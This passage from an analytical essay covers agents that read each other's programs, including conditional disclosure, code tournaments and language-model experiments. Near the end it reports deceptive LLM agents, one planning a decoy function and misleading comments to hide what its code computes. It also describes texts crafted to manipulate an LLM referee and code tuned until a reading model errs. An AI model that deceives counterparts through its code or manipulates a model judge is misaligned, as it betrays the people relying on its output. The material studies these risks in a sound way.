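Despite these costs, an owner may gain by making its agent easier to read. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) mentions that a player who wants trust might simplify its robot or pay part of the cost of simulating it. In the example of Alice and Bobble's assistant, Alice walks away if a check costs her more than $20,000. If the check cost $24,000, Bobble could pay $5,000 of it. Alice would then pay only $19,000, so the assistant would be worth using. Bobble would still gain about $20,800 on average, compared with nothing if Alice left.

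### Disclosure on conditions

Sometimes an agent can't reveal a helpful fact without also revealing a harmful one. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries in a dispute over territory. The first proposes a split without knowing how strong the second's army is, and if the second refuses, they go to war. If the first thinks the army is probably weak, it offers too little, and the second fights if its army is strong.

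The second country could prevent the war by letting inspectors see its army, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. The first country would gain from a sneak attack if it knew the weak point, but it wouldn't risk one otherwise, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. The second country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens although both sides would prefer a settlement.

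A well-known result in economics is that parties who can prove good news about themselves usually do, because others take silence as bad news. The example is an exception because even a strong country has a reason to stay silent.

DiGiovanni and Clifton let each player submit a program that discloses the player's secrets only if the other player's program meets certain conditions. The second country's program could reveal everything if the first country's program offers a split that reflects the true balance of strength and doesn't attack the weak point. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes the first country. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support every feasible outcome in which each player does at least as well as it would under the worst punishment. This includes all efficient outcomes, where nobody could gain without someone else losing. If players could only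 report their secrets without proof, some of these outcomes would be impossible because somebody would have a reason to lie.

Two programs that each wait for the other to disclose could wait forever. The paper's first solution is to disclose only to the exact programs that the players agreed on, which is as fragile as CliqueBot. Its second solution extends the ε-grounded program so that, with a small probability ε, each program discloses and cooperates unconditionally. A cheating program can exploit this, but when ε is 0.01 it gains at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff.

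The other side has to read the program to see its conditions, but the same code may contain the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy in a separate module that the owner can show without the private data. Alternatively, each agent could put a copy of itself into a secure box, where the copies would read each other's full code and report only the agreed moves and disclosures. If a copy tried to send out anything else that the other side had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents. Cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result without showing each other their data might serve the same purpose.

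The box doesn't need to make any decisions, but both sides have to trust whoever built it. Conditions on disclosure protect a secret only if they bind everyone who learns it. If the first country's program promises not to attack but its generals receive the inspectors' report, the generals can still attack next year.

### Proving one property without showing the code

For a single deal, the cable maker may not have to disclose any code. It could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its program sends a release order if and only if the shipyard's agent does, and attestation to show that it is running that program. The shipyard would learn nothing about prices or suppliers. The cable maker could still change other parts of the program undetected, but those changes couldn't affect this deal, because the changed program would have to pass the same check.

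The property has to be specific enough to achieve this. A proof that the agent ships in 99 per cent of deals lets the cable maker choose the 1 per cent in which it doesn't ship, and it could choose the most valuable ones.

Even a zero-knowledge proof reveals that its statement is true, and a series of such proofs can reveal a secret. Suppose the shipyard knows that the cable maker's lowest price is between €1,000 and €3,000. It asks for a proof of whether the cable maker's agent would accept €2,000, then €1,500 or €2,500 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so after 11 questions the shipyard knows the price to within €1. The agent should therefore refuse all questions about its lowest price, even those whose answers would help it, because if it refused only when the answer would hurt it, each refusal would reveal the answer.

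## Experiments with agents that read each other's code

### The LessWrong tournaments

In 2013 a LessWrong contributor held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which every program received its opponent's source code. Entrants wrote their programs in Scheme, a language in which one program can easily run another. Each program played one game against each of the others and had ten seconds to choose. Mutual defection gave each side 1 point. A program that crashed or ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if it had played a defector.

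*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries, and the top three all ignored the opponent's code and chose their moves at random. This worked partly because many of the other programs judged an opponent by running it. Suppose a program cooperates with opponents that, when it runs them, cooperate with it and defect against DefectBot. An opponent that tosses a coin passes both checks one time in four, and then defects in the real game half the time. Running the opponent ten times would usually reveal that its moves were random, but few entrants had expected so many random players.

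Luck also affected the ranking. Three entries were the same program, CooperateBot, but scored 24, 26 and 28. One reader ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores.

| Entrant | What the program did | Original score (rank) | Average of 100 reruns (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBots, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 (joint 7th) | 37.08 (1st) |
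| selbram | Defected in every game of the original tournament | 34 (joint 4th) | 36.15 (2nd) |
| Margaret Sy | Defected 80% of the time, at random | 39 (1st) | 34.95 (3rd) |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Tossed a fair coin | 36 (3rd) | 32.48 (6th) |
| rpglover64 | Tossed a fair coin | 38 (2nd) | 32.03 (7th) |

The two programs that overtook random play almost always defected. Defection worked because the other programs were bad at recognising it. A commenter looked at the programs that had cooperated with selbram's and found that all but two would always have cooperated with DefectBot as well. One of them chose its move by searching the opponent's text for words such as "quine" and "eval", and it finished last. Another entrant's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used a common Scheme command.

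One commenter suggested letting entrants attach machine-checkable proofs of claims about their own programs, which is the idea behind proof-carrying code. The next tournament, in 2014, made simulation easier instead. Its 11 programs could run each other but not read each other's source code, and each match lasted 100 rounds. A program scored 3 points in a round when both cooperated, 1 when both defected, and 5 when it alone defected.

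A fixed number of rounds is a problem for tit for tat, which can't punish a defection in round 100, the last round. A program that can simulate its opponent's future moves can punish that defection in advance. One entrant later described a strategy that defects from round 98 onwards if its simulation shows that the opponent will defect in round 99 or 100. An opponent that planned to defect only in the last round would then get at most 2 points from the last three rounds, instead of the 9 it would have earned by cooperating throughout.

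The organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times, eliminating the lower-scoring half of the programs after each stage. In 963 runs, the same three programs reached the final and cooperated throughout. All three used simulation to find out whether the opponent would punish a defection. Repeated play, rather than simulation, may explain much of their success. A program that never simulated its opponents, but punished those that departed from tit for tat, had the second-highest average score, according to its author.

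### Learning agents

Adrian Hutter's *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) replaced handwritten programs with reinforcement learners, which adjust their behaviour after each game to earn more. Each learner could predict how the other would respond to it. To prevent an endless loop of predictions, each also had a small chance of moving without looking at the other, as the ε-grounded program does.

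Hutter's transparent learners came to cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when each also anticipated how the other would learn. In chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to give way, they had difficulty reaching a good outcome and sometimes ended up with the worst one for both. Transparency seems to have helped when both sides preferred the same cooperative outcome, and much less when they had to decide who would get the better deal. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites the study as showing that transparent learners don't settle on cooperation, which is a fair description of the chicken results but leaves out the cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

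### Can language models predict what a program will do?

Language models can read code in a way that the programs of 2013 couldn't. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this ability on 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library, each between 23 and 278 lines long. For each strategy, a model had to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers checked the predictions by running the programs.

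The test had three versions. The first used the original code. The second removed the comments and replaced the names of the strategies, since a model might predict what "TitForTat" does from its name alone. The third scrambled nearly all the names in the code, including those of variables and functions.

OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6 per cent on the original code, 88.0 per cent with the strategy names hidden and 84.2 per cent with everything scrambled. Models that didn't normally reason before answering did much better when told to. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent on the original code. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

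The models were significantly worse at predicting the 85 programs that use random numbers. This may be partly because the question asked what happened in one particular run, which the code of a random program doesn't settle. For example, a program that defects with a 7 per cent chance in each round has about a 48 per cent chance of getting through ten rounds without defecting, so nobody could work out from the code whether it defected in the researchers' run.

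If the shipyard could be 88 per cent sure that the cable maker's agent would match its move, it should ship the copper. This holds even if a lone cooperator would lose 10 instead of 1, because the threshold is then five sixths, or about 83 per cent. But the test covered only what a program does when its opponent cooperates. CooperateBot and tit for tat both cooperate in that case, although the shipyard has no reason to cooperate with CooperateBot. Testing what each program does when its opponent defects would distinguish them.

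A more serious problem is that nobody wrote these programs to mislead a reader. The cable maker could test its program on the shipyard's model before sending it, and keep changing the code until the model made a mistake. An average accuracy of 88 per cent gives little protection against an opponent that can choose from the other 12 per cent, a weakness that a sound proof checker doesn't have.

### Agents that write and rewrite their programs

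In the second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write the programs. All the agents used the same model, Kimi K2, but had different instructions:

- Cooperative agents were to maximise their score without deceiving or harming the opponent, and to defend themselves if necessary.
- Deceptive agents were to maximise their score and could mislead the opponent, including through the appearance of their code.
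- Payoff-seeking agents were simply to maximise their score.

Each pairing played ten periods, and the researchers repeated this ten times. At the start of a period, each agent saw the opponent's previous program and the history of play. It then wrote a plan in ordinary language and turned the plan into a Python program. The two programs received each other's current code and played the base game.

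The two base games were a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid and collect coins. A player gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour. A cooperative player therefore takes only coins of its own colour.

All three types generally scored highest against a cooperative agent. The deceptive and payoff-seeking agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. Deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents in either game. Payoff-seeking agents were the strongest in the Coin Game, while the results in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on the pairing.

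The researchers also measured how much each program used the opponent's code while running. This use was highest in the first period and then fell sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon found that simple variants of tit for tat worked well, and they stopped writing code to analyse the opponent and wrote shorter programs that responded to past moves. The agents themselves still paid attention to each other's programs. GPT-4o, which classified the strategies, judged that only 9.9 per cent of the later ones had no connection to the opponent's previous program.

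This makes the experiment weaker evidence about program equilibrium than it first appears. After the first period, most of the cooperation probably came from repetition, which can also produce cooperation between programs that can't read each other. The copper swap happens only once, so the shipyard's agent would be in the same position as the agents in the first period.

The programs had more reason to read each other's code in a smaller experiment. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with opponents whose code looks similar to their own, whereas CliqueBot requires an exact match. In ten matches of 20 rounds each, programs from separate agents cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

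So programs can cooperate without their authors first agreeing on the exact code. But the instructions made this easier by suggesting that programs start with cooperation and fall back on tit for tat when the analysis was unclear. They also suggested counting how often "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear in the opponent's code, a test that a dishonest author could pass by adding a few words.

### Which agents would spread?

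Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population of the three types. If xᵢ is the share of type i, its share changes at the rate

xᵢ × (average payoff of type i − average payoff of the whole population)

In the Coin Game, the payoff-seeking agents always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could end up all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the starting mix.

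The eight-program simulations by Duclaux and colleagues were more encouraging, since every population reached full cooperation when the programs were fully transparent. But that set included DUPOC, which never cooperates with a defector if its proof system is sound. The language models' programs had no such guarantee, and the researchers didn't use formal verification. They suggest that cooperation survived in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is easy to write as a program. A cooperative rule for the Coin Game is harder to write because it also has to deal with positions and movements.

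### Strategies written in ordinary language

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, argues that players no longer need to publish code. If a program sends its opponent's source to a language model and acts only on the summary, players might as well publish a description of their strategy instead. In Glass's game, one player has 60 units and either shares them equally or keeps them all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' descriptions and decides which choice the first player's strategy requires.

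Payoffs are logarithmic, so the second 30 units are worth much less than the first 30. Sharing lowers the player's payoff by 0.68 and raises the other's by 3.43, about five times as much. Each pair plays the game in both roles, which makes the two rounds together a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the copper swap, the ratio of gain to loss is three to one.

Glass compared nine strategies, described in about 500 words in total. Mirror, which shares if and only if the other player would share with it, won with a score of 59.06. A strategy that always shares came eighth with 48.08, and one that always takes came last with 40.43, because only the unconditional sharer gave it anything. By Glass's analysis, conditional cooperation also does best at the swap's ratio of three to one. It would lose to taking if the giver lost more by sharing than the recipient gained.

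When Mirror meets a copy of itself, its rule allows both to share or both to take. Löb's theorem resolves this ambiguity for FairBot, but Mirror has no such mechanism, so the language model acting as referee chose sharing. Glass accepts that this outcome comes from the referee, not from the strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 made the same choice, and they agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively. Two companies that each used their own model would still depend on both models resolving the ambiguity in the same way.

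Agents that understood each other perfectly didn't always cooperate. A strategy called Cooperation coalition takes from players that would share with a defector, because they make defection profitable. Another, called Chivalry, takes from anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer. Both cooperate with copies of themselves and with Mirror. But they take from each other because of what each correctly reads in the other's description.

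The tournament also didn't test the model on descriptions written to manipulate it. When *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* invited people to submit strategies, a reader predicted that the best entries would be texts that make a language model favour their author, regardless of the opponent's strategy. According to a reply, people review the entries and reject clear attempts to do this. The shipyard would have to do this review itself, and the author would have much more to gain than a contestant. The risk of manipulation is a good reason to keep the code, because a fixed program that checks a proof doesn't follow instructions hidden in the text it is checking.

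### Other ways to get language models to cooperate

Agents may also be able to cooperate without reading each other's strategies. According to Glass, *CoopEval* (Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) compared four other bases for cooperation among language-model agents: repeated play, reputation, mediators and binding contracts. It found that models with stronger reasoning were more likely to defect in a single game.

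Glass suggests that the same models might cooperate if they could read the other side's strategy. That fits the theory of program games, but Glass's tournament doesn't test the idea, because the model there carried out strategies that had already been written and had no payoff of its own. A direct test would have the same models play the same one-shot game with and without access to each other's programs, and compare the results with those for a binding contract.

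### The model that wrote the program

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's repeated games, each agent could read its opponent's program, but not the opponent's instructions or the plan from which it wrote the program. In one run of the Coin Game, a deceptive agent planned to calculate its opponent's next move and hide that it was doing so. The plan called for a decoy function, harmless-looking names, and comments describing the program as a slightly improved simple rule. The finished program had neither the decoy nor the comments, and its calculation was easy to see.

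As with a legible representative, the hidden plan doesn't matter for a single deal if the program has the right property and controls the goods. But if the companies trade every week and the model writes a new program each time, the shipyard has to check each new program before it ships the goods.
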